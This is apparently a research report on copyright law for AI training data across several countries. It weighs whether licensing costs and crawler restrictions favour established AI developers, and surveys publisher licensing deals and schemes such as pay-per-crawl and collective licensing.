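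The second reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but a recital is not binding in itself, and a company facing a large fine would surely contest that reading. Even if the Commission wins, its powers don't give publishers a copyright claim over training in Texas. A developer can still avoid the duty by keeping its model out of the EU, but it would then lose the European market.

### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use a work if the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Data analysis, such as counting which words follow each other in a novel, doesn't have that purpose, so the law permits it for companies as well as researchers. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out.

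The permission doesn't apply if the developer also intends people to enjoy the work, for example by training a model to reproduce a particular author's text, or if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It also suggests that getting around measures such as robots.txt may count against a developer when a site evidently plans to sell its articles as such a database. A Japanese newspaper that wants to be paid for training therefore has a better case if it packages its archive as a data product than if it only objects to the training.

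Article 30-4 gives less protection to services that answer questions by fetching articles and showing readers their contents. Three of Japan's largest newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, *Nikkei* and *Asahi*, sued one such service, Perplexity, in August 2025.

### Singapore

Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which it expressly defines to include using works as examples to improve a computer program. The exception covers commercial developers. Owners can't remove it by contract, so a website's terms can't override it by forbidding AI training.

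Copyright owners in Singapore can still control access. A developer must have lawful access to the work, which it doesn't have if it gets around a paywall. It also must not knowingly use an infringing copy. A paywall is therefore more useful to a publisher there than an opt-out, but the publisher has to pay for the software and loses readers.

The Act also lets a developer share its copies only for joint research or to let others verify its results. Singapore's exception is one of the world's most permissive for training, and a company there can crawl the web and train a commercial model. But it can't rely on the exception to publish a dataset like FineWeb for everyone.

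Foreign developers can use either country's rule by copying and training there, which may only mean renting computers in a local data centre. But the rules protect only the training, so a model trained in Tokyo still has to meet the AI Act's conditions in Europe, and a German court that follows *GEMA* could find that what the model has memorised infringes copyright.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has had a copyright exception for text and data mining since 2014, but it covers only non-commercial research. A company training a commercial model there needs permission for nearly everything it copies. In December 2024 the government proposed replacing this with something close to the EU's opt-out system. The consultation received about 11,500 responses. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted to require licences in all cases and 3% supported the government's plan. Respondents were self-selected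 and many were artists and writers, so the figures reflect the strength of opposition in the creative industries rather than public opinion. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option, and the existing law remains in force.

The old law is strict, but it may achieve little, as *Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from LAION's lists. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it had taken place in Britain. The High Court therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful.

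Getty still argued that offering Stable Diffusion in Britain broke the law against importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work, which applies even if someone made the copy abroad. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow claim about its trademarks, which had shown up as watermarks on some generated images. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on what counts as an infringing copy.

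The Munich court decided *GEMA* a week later, and commentators such as Hacker (2026, *AI in EU Law*) treat the two rulings as divergent. Different facts may partly explain this. GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced its lyrics with little prompting, whereas nobody proved that Stable Diffusion had stored Getty's photographs. An English court might reach a different result if a newspaper showed that a model could reproduce its articles.

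For now, a British startup has to buy licences to train at home, while an American competitor can train in the United States and sell the model to British customers. The startup can also rent computers abroad, as Stability did. The full cost falls on those who can't easily move, such as a company working with a hospital's or publisher's data that has to stay in the country.

### Australia

Australia has no exception for text and data mining and no general fair use rule, so a developer who copies text there for commercial training normally needs permission. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the possibility of an exception. Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly, and in October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. The government instead asked an advisory group to consider whether Australia needs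 a paid collective licensing scheme, under which developers would deal with one body rather than each copyright owner. The issue was still in dispute in late 2026.

Under Australia's present law, developers bear the cost, but few large models come from Australia, and foreign companies can train elsewhere. A licensing scheme that covered only copying within the country would not reach those companies either. To collect from them, the government would probably have to tie payment to selling a model in Australia, just as the EU ties its AI Act duties to selling a model in the EU.

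### India

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay royalties to a single national body, which would distribute the money to creators. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty rate as a share of revenue, and a developer would owe nothing until it started to make money from its model.

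The proposed licence would relieve developers of checking opt-outs on millions of websites, and a startup would not have to pay for licences before it had customers. Owners would lose the right to refuse the use of their work. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented from the proposal and asked instead for a data-mining exception with an opt-out, which would cost its members less. How well such a licence would work depends largely on how the money is divided among millions of owners.

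The committee wanted to calculate royalties on worldwide revenue, which would make a large company's bill much higher than a royalty on its Indian sales alone. But the licence covers acts that Indian copyright law restricts, and a company that did all its copying in Texas could argue that it never needed one. India could make payment a condition of doing business there. It is one of the largest markets for chatbots, so few developers would want to leave, but a small foreign company might decide that its few Indian customers weren't worth a levy on its worldwide revenue.

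## Would restrictions favour the companies already ahead?

Restrictions on web text would probably favour established AI developers, but some kinds would do so much more than others. Crawler blocks alone take the same new articles away from everyone who relies on crawling. If archives also delete old articles, or if developers have to pay to train on them, established companies will have text or money that newcomers lack. Companies that follow the leaders on small budgets could lose the most. For a company trying to overtake the leaders, the cost of computing is a bigger obstacle than restrictions on text.

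The table shows how five possible advantages depend on what publishers or lawmakers restrict.

| Advantage of established developers | Limits on collecting | Limits on keeping | Limits on using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old copies | Small while public archives offer the same text | Large | None, if the rule covers old copies |
| More customers to share the cost of a licence | For new text from sites that block | For deleted text too | For all text the rule covers |
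| Exclusive deals | For new text | For old text too | For both, even if rivals hold copies |
| Money to survive lawsuits | Some, over access to sites | Little | Large |
| User data as a substitute | For new text | For old text too | For both |

### Old copies

If public archives delete their copies of articles, established developers that already have copies gain an advantage, because newcomers have to license the same articles or do without. A duty to license training text would reduce this advantage.

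Google's collection of scanned books is one such stock. In *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, Carrier and Slater (2025) put it at 40 million books, which cost Google hundreds of millions of dollars to scan. They warn that if developers may not use pirated collections, each newcomer will have to scan millions of books before it can compete. Anthropic has done something similar with second-hand books, but only a company with plenty of money could do the same. Legislators may be reluctant to protect piracy as a way into the market.

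Copies of web data lose value as they age. The economist Peukert described an experiment with personalised news recommendations in the University of Chicago's ProMarket in November 2025. Without new data on what each reader clicked, the benefit of personalisation disappeared after a day and a half. Training text loses value much more slowly, since an explanation of photosynthesis written ten years ago is still useful. But newcomers can get some of the benefit of old text by starting from an open-weight model.

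### What a licence costs per customer

A licence favours large companies if its price doesn't depend on the buyer's size. Suppose two chatbot companies each need a licence that costs $100 million a year, and each earns $20 a month, or $240 a year, from every subscriber.

| | 100 million customers | 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence, cost per customer | $1 | $100 |
| Flat licence, share of revenue | 0.4% | 42% |
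| Fee of 2% of revenue, cost per customer | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Fee of 2% of revenue, total | $480 million | $4.8 million |

The flat licence would probably ruin the small company but would be a minor expense for the large one. The percentage fee takes the same share of revenue from both, but it would cost the large company almost five times as much as the flat licence, so large developers have a good reason to prefer flat prices. The two arrangements cost the same for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

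Publishers can charge small developers less than large ones. Selling an archive a second time costs almost nothing, so a publisher would rather take $1 million from a small developer than lose the sale. But a small developer can do little to reduce the cost of making the deals. Peukert points out that negotiating, auditing and integrating large licences takes specialised staff. Carrier and Slater add that there is no official register of who owns what. People who comment on a newspaper's website own their comments, most books still in copyright are out of print, and old contracts may not show whether the author or the publisher controls training rights. If each deal took $50,000 worth of staff time, a developer that needed 1,000 of them would spend $50 million before paying for any text.

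A legal duty to license would impose these costs on every developer it covers. Crawler blocks are less of a burden, because a developer can leave the blocked sites out. Many newcomers might do so, given how small the data compliance gap was in tests on small models.

### Is text or computing the bigger cost?

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives an estimated cost of over $100 million for training GPT-4, so a year of our hypothetical licence would have cost about as much as training the model once. Microsoft reportedly spent another $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models.

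Renting the chips to train GPT-5 would have cost roughly $90 million to $140 million. This figure is based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate, from August 2025, that the training run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It assumes that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 to $3 an hour, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100 in 2025, so the run would take about 46 million chip-hours. The real bill was much higher, because this leaves out staff, experiments and failed runs. The leading models of late 2026 may well have cost more. A $100 million licence would therefore be a substantial expense for a company building leading models, but not the main one.

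For a company close behind, the licence could easily be the main expense. By the same calculation, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index, needed about 4 million chip-hours of computing, worth $8 million to $12 million. The licence would cost roughly ten times as much. Moonshot is in China and might never have to buy it, but a similar startup in a country that required licences would have to.

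Vipra and Korinek expected a market with a few leaders and intense competition behind them, mainly because the most advanced models need such expensive computing. Making training text expensive would have relatively little effect on competition between the leaders, but it could do a lot of damage to the competition behind them, which gives customers cheaper alternatives.

### Exclusive deals, lawsuits and user data

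An exclusive licence keeps an archive away from competitors. Peukert notes that preferential terms, volume discounts or early access can have a similar effect without an exclusivity clause. An established company can often outbid a newcomer because it would lose more from the newcomer's access than the newcomer would gain. Suppose the established company would earn $10 billion a year if the newcomer lacked a certain archive, and $7 billion if the newcomer had it. Suppose too that the newcomer would earn $1 billion a year with the archive and nothing without it. The established company would then pay up to $3 billion a year for exclusivity, while the newcomer could offer at most $1 billion for access.

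An exclusive deal for an archive shuts out a newcomer only if the newcomer needs that archive. No single newspaper is likely to be that important to a general chatbot, so a developer that wanted to keep news from its rivals would need exclusive deals with most of the press. Such deals are a greater threat to competition in specialised fields, where one publisher may own most of the useful text. They are worth little if anyone may crawl the same pages and train on them, so limits on collecting and using text make them more attractive.

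Lawsuits are harder on small companies because damages don't shrink with the size of the defendant. Statutory damages for 100,000 registered works start at $75 million, however many customers the developer has. A startup may also run out of money before a court decides its case, as happened to Ross, which later lost. However, large companies are more attractive targets, since a publisher has little to gain by suing a company that can't pay. Much of the disadvantage for small companies comes from uncertainty about the law, so even a strict rule might be easier for a newcomer than years without a clear one.

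The largest platforms also have text that nobody else can use so freely. Carrier and Slater argue that the standard terms of Google and Meta effectively let them train on whatever people post on their services. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. Social media posts may be a good substitute for some parts of the web, though they are a poor one for investigative journalism. The models trained on openly licensed text were weakest in everyday knowledge, which people share on social media all the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable platform when they started, so only some of the established companies have this advantage.

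Chatbot providers get a separate advantage from their users' feedback. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek considered it minor compared with the advantage of spreading training costs over many users.

### The argument that data is not a barrier

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), Abbott and Marar argue that newcomers can get the data they need. They work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and they mainly criticise new antitrust regulation of AI rather than copyright.

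Abbott and Marar argue that a cost is a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy meant to remove it. A bakery has to buy an oven before it can open, but that doesn't justify government intervention. They treat the price of training data as the same kind of cost. If capital markets work well, they argue, investors will pay it for a newcomer with good prospects. By March 2024, the French startup Mistral had raised $553 million and Anthropic $5 billion. A licence costing $100 million a year would have used up all of Mistral's money in about five and a half years, leaving nothing for chips.

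This is a sensible test for costs that come with the technology, because removing them may do more harm than good. Forcing companies to share their data, for example, could discourage them from collecting it. But a cost that comes from a legal rule may be much easier to remove. If a duty to buy licences kept out useful competitors, relaxing it might well benefit consumers, and the duty would then be a barrier by Abbott and Marar's own definition.

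The economist George Stigler defined a barrier differently, as a cost that newcomers have to bear and established companies do not. By that definition, newcomers would face a barrier if Common Crawl deleted text it once gave away and they then had to pay for it. The cost of computing would not be a barrier, at least when everyone has to buy chips at the same price.

Abbott and Marar also argue that data owners have an incentive to sell to large and small companies alike, because selling text to one buyer doesn't use it up. That is true unless one buyer pays more for exclusivity than all the others would pay for access. For such cases, Abbott and Marar would rely on existing American antitrust law. A dominant developer that bought exclusive rights to a dataset to keep it from competitors could be liable for monopolisation. It would have a defence if it had a legitimate business reason or if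 competitors could easily find a substitute. The risk of liability may deter the worst deals, but Abbott and Marar themselves say antitrust litigation takes years and costs millions of dollars, and a startup may not last that long.

Abbott and Marar argue more convincingly that the quality of data and what a developer does with it matter more than the amount. A face-recognition system trained on 100,000 varied faces should work better in a large American city than one trained on a million faces of a single race or gender. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI, yet OpenAI's chatbot became the most popular. Abbott and Marar also expect better training methods, such as those that made DeepSeek's models cheap, to keep reducing the need for data.

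Synthetic data is part of their case too, though they accept that it can't fully replace real-world data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) explains that it works better in some fields than others because its quality depends on how well its makers understand what the data should represent. A program given the rules of chess can generate any number of valid games, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for how people behave. This fits the results for MixtureVitae, where synthetic text helped with mathematics but not with everyday knowledge. Generating the data also takes computing power, so, as Vipra and Korinek point out, computing becomes a more important barrier when developers replace collected data with synthetic data.

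The main weakness of Abbott and Marar's case is that most of their evidence comes from a time when web text was free. They cite the many companies that caught up with GPT-4, and they list Common Crawl and The Pile among the open datasets that reduce the cost of entry. This is good evidence that newcomers can compete with access to open data, but it doesn't show that they could still compete without it.

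Abbott and Marar give reasons to doubt that data is a barrier today, but their criticism of privacy regulation also gives reason to expect that restrictions could make it one. They report that after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, small companies bore a disproportionate share of the burden and the largest technology firms gained ground. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more business. A duty to license training text, or to check millions of sites for opt-outs, would also create fixed costs.

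### Fewer developers and fewer publishers

Peukert thinks licensing could concentrate both sides of the market. Only a few developers can afford many large deals, and only the largest publishers and platforms have the staff and bargaining power to negotiate them. Freelance journalists and small forums are left out, even if their text is just as useful. Some of them may then put their work behind a paywall or publish less. Small developers, who depend most on the open web, would have worse training text and therefore worse models, and some would leave the market.

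In the long run this could hurt the publishers too. With fewer developers competing for their archives, publishers would have to accept lower prices, while the remaining developers could charge their users more. A newspaper that helps to close the commons in order to sell licences might therefore end up with only two or three possible buyers. Peukert offers this as a prediction and doesn't measure how far it has already happened. His preferred solution is a statutory licence open to every developer. (He belongs to two German collecting societies, which are the kind of body that might administer one, and Google is among the companies that have supported his research with money or data.)

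Carrier and Slater also expect large developers and large media companies to benefit at everyone else's expense, but they want to prevent this by keeping copyright narrow. They cite several cases in which American courts stopped copyright owners from blocking a new technology. The Supreme Court refused to let broadcasters block cable television or let film studios block the video recorder. Another court allowed the software company Connectix to copy Sony's code while working out how to make PlayStation games run on ordinary computers. It held that copyright gave Sony no monopoly over the devices that could play its games.

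In these cases the copyright owners were mostly protecting their own business against the newcomer, as Westlaw's owner was against Ross. Most newspapers don't sell general chatbots and have no reason to favour OpenAI over a startup if both pay. The cases are therefore a better guide to competition between a newcomer and the owner of the text than to competition between two chatbot companies that want to license the same articles.

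Carrier and Slater's examples of concentrated ownership also come mainly from film, music and pictures. Getty says it has 625 million items in its collection, so a developer can get a great many pictures through one deal. Ownership of text on the web is much more scattered. A few publishers are therefore less likely to be able to force developers to pay excessive prices, but a developer has to make far more deals to replace what Common Crawl supplied.

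### Two economic models

Economists have built formal models of how copyright should apply to AI training. The two main ones described here each include only one AI company, so they can't show whether newcomers would be at a disadvantage. They can still help identify when free training text benefits society as a whole and when paying for it might lead to better AI models.

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that there are so many creators that the AI company can't negotiate with them. The creators decide how good to make their work, and the company decides how good to make its product. Training on the creators' work reduces the company's costs, but it also lets some users get the content of a work from the AI without buying the original. Let γ measure how much the creators' work reduces training costs, and let h be the average chance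 that an AI user can get a work this way. With the simple cost functions that Gans uses for illustration, having no copyright on training is better for society than full copyright if

γ > h² / (2(1 − h))

Free training is better if γ exceeds about 0.006 when h is 0.1, 0.25 when h is 0.5, and 1.6 when h is 0.8. It is therefore better unless chatbots replace the originals on a large scale. Even when h is 0.5, free training is better if the creators' work reduces the cost of a given quality of AI by a little over 3%.

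The threshold is so low because Gans assumes that nobody can negotiate a licence, so under full copyright the company trains on none of the work. Developers do license some text, so copyright would do less harm to society than Gans's model implies. In an early draft of the paper, Gans also considered small AI models, whose developers could negotiate with creators, and found that copyright was then better than no copyright. A startup that needs one specialised archive may be closer to that case.

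Gans proposes a third arrangement, under which the company may train on everything but must compensate any creator whose losses exceed a certain threshold. This gives creators more reason to produce good work than they would have without copyright. In the version published in 2026, Gans still concludes that this could be better than either full copyright or none. It might suit newcomers, since a chatbot with few users can't take many customers from a newspaper. But a newcomer wouldn't know in advance how much it would owe, which could put off investors, and proving the losses in court would cost both sides money.

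*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024; revised December 2025) presents a model in which creators can also use the AI themselves. In each of two periods, the most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled produce nothing. Between the periods, the AI company improves its AI using older text and good human work from the first period. It pays a fee set by a regulator for each piece it uses. Yang and Zhang assume that competition forces the company to offer creators the best deal it can without making a loss.

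In their numerical examples, raising the quality of the model from X₁ to X₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, takes an amount of text equal to

Q = (1/k) × ln((1 − X₁) / (1 − X₂))

where k measures how efficiently the company trains. Each halving of the remaining distance to a perfect model takes the same amount of text, so going from 0.7 to 0.85 takes as much as going from 0.4 to 0.7.

If there is plenty of old text, a fee of zero gives the best AI model, the highest income for creators in the second period and the greatest benefit to society. If old text has run out, free training can backfire, because more creators switch to AI and fewer produce the human work the company needs. In the examples, a moderate fee then gives the best results. A very high fee doesn't help creators, because the company stops buying. The right fee also depends on whether the law protects works made with AI. Strong protection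 draws creators away from working by hand, which makes paying for human work more important.

Yang and Zhang think that language models are already close to running out of old text to train on. If so, publishers have a reasonable argument that free training will eventually harm developers too. But in their model, a company pays for each piece of text it uses, however many customers it has. Two companies that trained equally good models on the same text would owe the same amount, even if one had a hundred times as many customers. With competitors of different sizes, the fee would therefore work much like the flat $100 million licence.

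The model also leaves out user feedback, which Yang and Zhang acknowledge can be important in training. Including it would probably make the outlook worse for newcomers, who have fewer users to learn from.

### How restrictions can hurt the leaders

Established developers also need new text, because people expect a chatbot to know about recent events, which their old copies don't cover. Established developers are also easier for publishers to find, sue and bargain with than an unknown startup, which may ignore the opt-outs that the leaders have agreed to respect. Newcomers can also make up for some missing text by training on the leading models' answers.

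The open archives helped large companies as well as small ones, since Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also trained on free text. Such text is most useful to the companies with the most chips to train on it. Closing the archives would therefore hurt the largest developers too, and they might lose more than anyone else if we count only the text they could no longer use.

The effect of restrictions on competition depends on what data each developer can use instead. Universities and volunteer groups usually have the fewest alternatives, and they are also the most likely to publish their data and methods for others to build on.

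Restrictions could also help newcomers that own a valuable archive and want to build their own AI. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a language model on its own collection of financial documents, which competitors could not download. But it also used free datasets such as The Pile, because even a company with decades of financial news needs ordinary text to teach a model general language.

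## What do content licensing deals show about who can buy access?

The companies known to pay millions of dollars a year for text are all very large. Smaller AI companies usually pay for licences with a share of their revenue or a fee for each use. Publishers often sell the same text to several competing developers. This evidence is incomplete because most contracts are secret.

### Prices and terms

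A licence can cover training, live retrieval (where a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question) or both. Most of the terms below come from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by a public relations trade site. The prices come from press reports, and companies have confirmed few of them.

| Buyer | Seller | Reported price | Length | Use | Seller's other AI customers |
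|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | $250 million or more in total | 5 years from May 2024 | Retrieval, training unclear | Meta, Apple |
| Meta | News Corp | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years from March 2026 | Both | OpenAI, Apple |
| Google | Reddit | About $60 million a year | From February 2024 | Both | OpenAI |
| Amazon | *The New York Times* | $20–25 million a year | Several years from May 2025 | Both | None known |
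| OpenAI | Axel Springer | About $13 million a year | 3 years from December 2023 | Both | Microsoft |
| OpenAI | *Financial Times* | $5–10 million a year | Several years from April 2024 | Archive and new articles | Google, Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Publisher of *The Times of India* | About $5 million a year | From September 2026 | Not public | Google |
| OpenAI | Indian Express Group | About $3 million a year | From September 2026 | Not public | None known |
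| Snowflake | 17 publishers | Six figures | From June 2026 | Retrieval | Varies |
| Bria | Members of the News/Media Alliance | Half of the revenue | From March 2026 | Retrieval | Varies |
| Anthropic | Associated Press | Not public | Reported November 2026 | Retrieval of election results | OpenAI, Google, Snowflake |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and others | Wikimedia Foundation | Not public | Google since 2022 | Live feed, usable for both | Anyone may use the text |

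OpenAI's five deals with reported prices cost a combined $76 million to $81 million a year, assuming News Corp receives $50 million a year. OpenAI has more than 20 other public deals, so its total may well exceed the hypothetical $100 million licence in the previous section. News Corp's share alone is at least four times the estimated computing cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Only about a fifth of the deals on Everything-PR's list include a price, and reports of deals can be wrong. In 2024 The Information reported that Google would pay News Corp $5 million to $6 million a year for AI content. News Corp replied that it had no AI licensing deal with Google, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

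### Are the deals exclusive?

The law professor Kristelia García argues that leading AI companies are locking out startups by buying "exclusive access" to archives, citing OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, and Amazon's with *The New York Times*. But Reddit had already licensed its posts to Google when it signed with OpenAI, the Associated Press has also made a deal with Google, and News Corp has made deals with Meta and Apple. In November, Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the magazine publisher had added Meta to its earlier deals with OpenAI and Amazon.

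The *Times* is the only one of García's four sellers with just one known AI customer, Amazon. It may have promised Amazon exclusivity, or it may not have agreed on a price with anyone else. It is also suing OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and Brave, which rules out some obvious buyers for now.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) also say in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that technology firms are locking up data through exclusive agreements. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two nonprofits that campaign for open access to information. The known deals don't support this claim for the news market. But a contract can favour one buyer without being exclusive, for example by giving it new articles earlier or letting only that buyer train on the archive. Outsiders can't tell how common such clauses are.

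No one can buy exclusive access to Wikipedia's text, because its licence lets anyone copy it. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, sells fast and reliable delivery of articles as they change. Its customers include small companies such as PleIAs, which led the work on *Common Corpus*, and the search engine Ecosia. A startup that can't afford the service can still download Wikipedia. This arrangement probably disadvantages newcomers the least, but it works only for a publisher that already lets anyone copy its text.

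### Who buys?

Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 public deals between January 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI made 24 of them, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. The newsletter's founder, Rob Kelly, is enthusiastic about licensing, but the count relies mostly on announcements and news reports that others can check. Kelly also quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If that is roughly right, the public deals are a poor guide to how many small companies buy text, because startups' purchases rarely make the news.

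Some known buyers are small. Mistral has a deal with the news agency AFP. Perplexity shares advertising revenue with USA Today Co., and ProRata, which runs an AI search service, gives half its revenue to more than 500 publications. The dataset *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* records that the academic publisher Wiley licensed material to Potato, a startup that makes tools for reviewing papers and planning experiments. Some buyers don't develop AI models. The Australian publisher Nine licensed articles to two Australian companies for their internal AI systems before it signed with Microsoft, according to AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026).

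The largest developers are not the only buyers, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon made every deal in the table worth a reported $3 million a year or more. They can also pay partly in products, while a startup has much less to offer besides cash. OpenAI's deal with the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* includes access to its coding agent and business software, and Village Media, a Canadian local news company, received funding, credits and technical support.

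Publishers also sue some smaller developers over text they license to larger ones. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reports that 14 publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI startup, in February 2025. Six of them, including *The Atlantic*, Vox Media and Condé Nast, have deals with OpenAI, either directly or through their owner. CNN licenses to Meta and Google but sued Perplexity in May 2026 after failing to agree on terms with it. Perplexity's offer isn't public, so the suit could reflect a low bid, a high price or both.

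Anthropic's case shows that a company can develop frontier AI models without a publicly known news licence. According to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), the company relied on fair use while its rivals paid, and its settlement with authors was for past piracy. The report of its deal with the Associated Press is based on two unnamed people. A newcomer could try the same approach, but it would need to be as able as Anthropic to survive a lawsuit.

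In *Demystifying licensing debates*, Padilla and Prasad argue that the market can set most terms because a developer that dislikes a publisher's price can use other text. Anthropic went without the licences, but this doesn't show that it used other text instead. Padilla and Prasad are economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon and draw on their work on licensing disputes. Interested companies have also supported other economic work on this subject, including Biga's and Peukert's. García reports no conflicts of interest.

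### From training to answers

The deals now have less to do with training. Kelly counted 12 deals in 2023, and two of them gave the buyer live access or required it to credit the source. The projection for 2026 was 34 out of 36 deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), based on a later version of Kelly's list, also describes the deals as moving away from training.

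One likely reason is that a developer can get old articles from Common Crawl but needs a publisher's cooperation for a steady supply of new ones. The 2025 rulings that training on books was fair use may also have contributed, by giving developers less reason to pay for training licences. A newcomer that only wants to train a model may therefore lose little by having no news licence while the old copies remain available, but one that wants its chatbot to answer questions about this morning's news has a harder time.

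### Are small publishers left out?

Small publishers seldom get the publicized licensing deals. CJR reports that the vast majority of news publishers lack the means for either a formal deal or a lawsuit. In the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, an industry expert says that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI now has deals with two newspaper groups in India and three media groups in France, but all five are large.

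Other arrangements reach many more publishers. Google's pilot programme pays more than 400 publications for extra rights to their content, and about 2,200 members of the News/Media Alliance can opt in to the deal with Bria, which supplies text to companies' internal AI systems. Small publishers can often take part, but nobody has shown that they earn much. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves", though he regards News Corp's deal with OpenAI as an exception.

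### Pay-per-crawl

Cloudflare began testing pay-per-crawl in July 2025. A site owner sets a price per request and decides which crawlers to charge, block or admit free. To pay, an AI company registers with Cloudflare and signs its crawler's requests to prove who sent them, according to TelecomTalk's *Cloudflare Launches Pay Per Crawl to Help Publishers Monetise AI Access*. When the crawler requests a paid page, Cloudflare returns the price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the AI company and passes the money to the site owner.

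This works only if the site routes its traffic through Cloudflare. According to Chowdhury, the service was still in private beta in September 2026. Publishers' earnings from it are not public.

Cloudflare now considers the number of crawls a poor measure of value. Conroy points out in *Making AI search smarter* that an AI service may cite a page in thousands of answers after a single crawl, or may crawl a page repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is therefore turning the scheme into Pay Per Use, which Conroy calls an experiment. The first two partners Cloudflare named are small AI search companies. Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy single articles without an upfront commitment.

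Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta version on 30 September. AI companies report how often they use each publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payment. Publishers therefore rely on the buyers to count honestly. Southern's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026) reports that a related product, now in closed beta, charges agents for each request.

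### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard for stating a price in robots.txt. According to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*, a site can offer its content free, ask to be credited, or charge by subscription, by crawl or by "inference", meaning each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. Like the rest of robots.txt, these terms don't block anything by themselves.

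The nonprofit behind the standard also negotiates for publishers as a group, much as music societies do for songwriters. It began as the RSL Collective and became the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026. An AI company buys one licence for everything in the collective, for a fee that depends on the company's revenue. The collective divides the money among publishers according to use. Deck (2026) quotes an example in Nieman Lab in which a publisher may get less if an AI product uses its article only to check a fact. Publishers that join can still sell directly to AI companies.

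More than 3,000 media brands and other content owners had joined the RSL Collective by the launch in November, according to the press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). The collective had one commercial buyer, Yahoo, which will use the content in its AI search service, Scout. Yahoo helped develop RSL and has a representative on the collective's technical steering committee, so its deal is hardly an independent test of demand. The fee is not public.

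Forecasts of licensing revenue are much larger than sales so far. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that RSL's head of partnerships spoke in April of a "$100 billion opportunity for publishers". Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That estimate comes from an economic model, and one licence at an undisclosed price does little to confirm it.

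### Publisher marketplaces

In a marketplace, publishers offer content on stated terms and AI companies choose what to use, without negotiating every contract from scratch. Microsoft runs the best-known one, the Publisher Content Marketplace. Its assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer, and Yahoo later joined the pilot. Microsoft pays People Inc., which publishes *People* and other magazines, each time it uses the publisher's content. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that People Inc. calls this "a la carte", in contrast to OpenAI's lump-sum payment.

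Snowflake, a data company, offers licensed articles to businesses that build AI agents on its platform. Its reported six-figure deals are with the publishers, so they don't show what a business would pay to use the articles. Microsoft and Snowflake compete with some of the companies that might buy articles through them, and a startup may not want a rival to see which articles it uses.

### Do these schemes make entry cheaper?

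Standard terms save a newcomer the staff time that hundreds of separate deals would take, and a fee linked to revenue spares it the fixed cost of a flat licence. Doug Leeds, who co-founded the licensing collective, makes this argument in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) and says that the percentage rises as a company's revenue grows. Leeds has a commercial interest in selling licences, but the reasoning is sound, though a high minimum fee would weaken it. Leeds told Digiday before the launch that there would probably be "some minimum thresholds", and their level isn't public.

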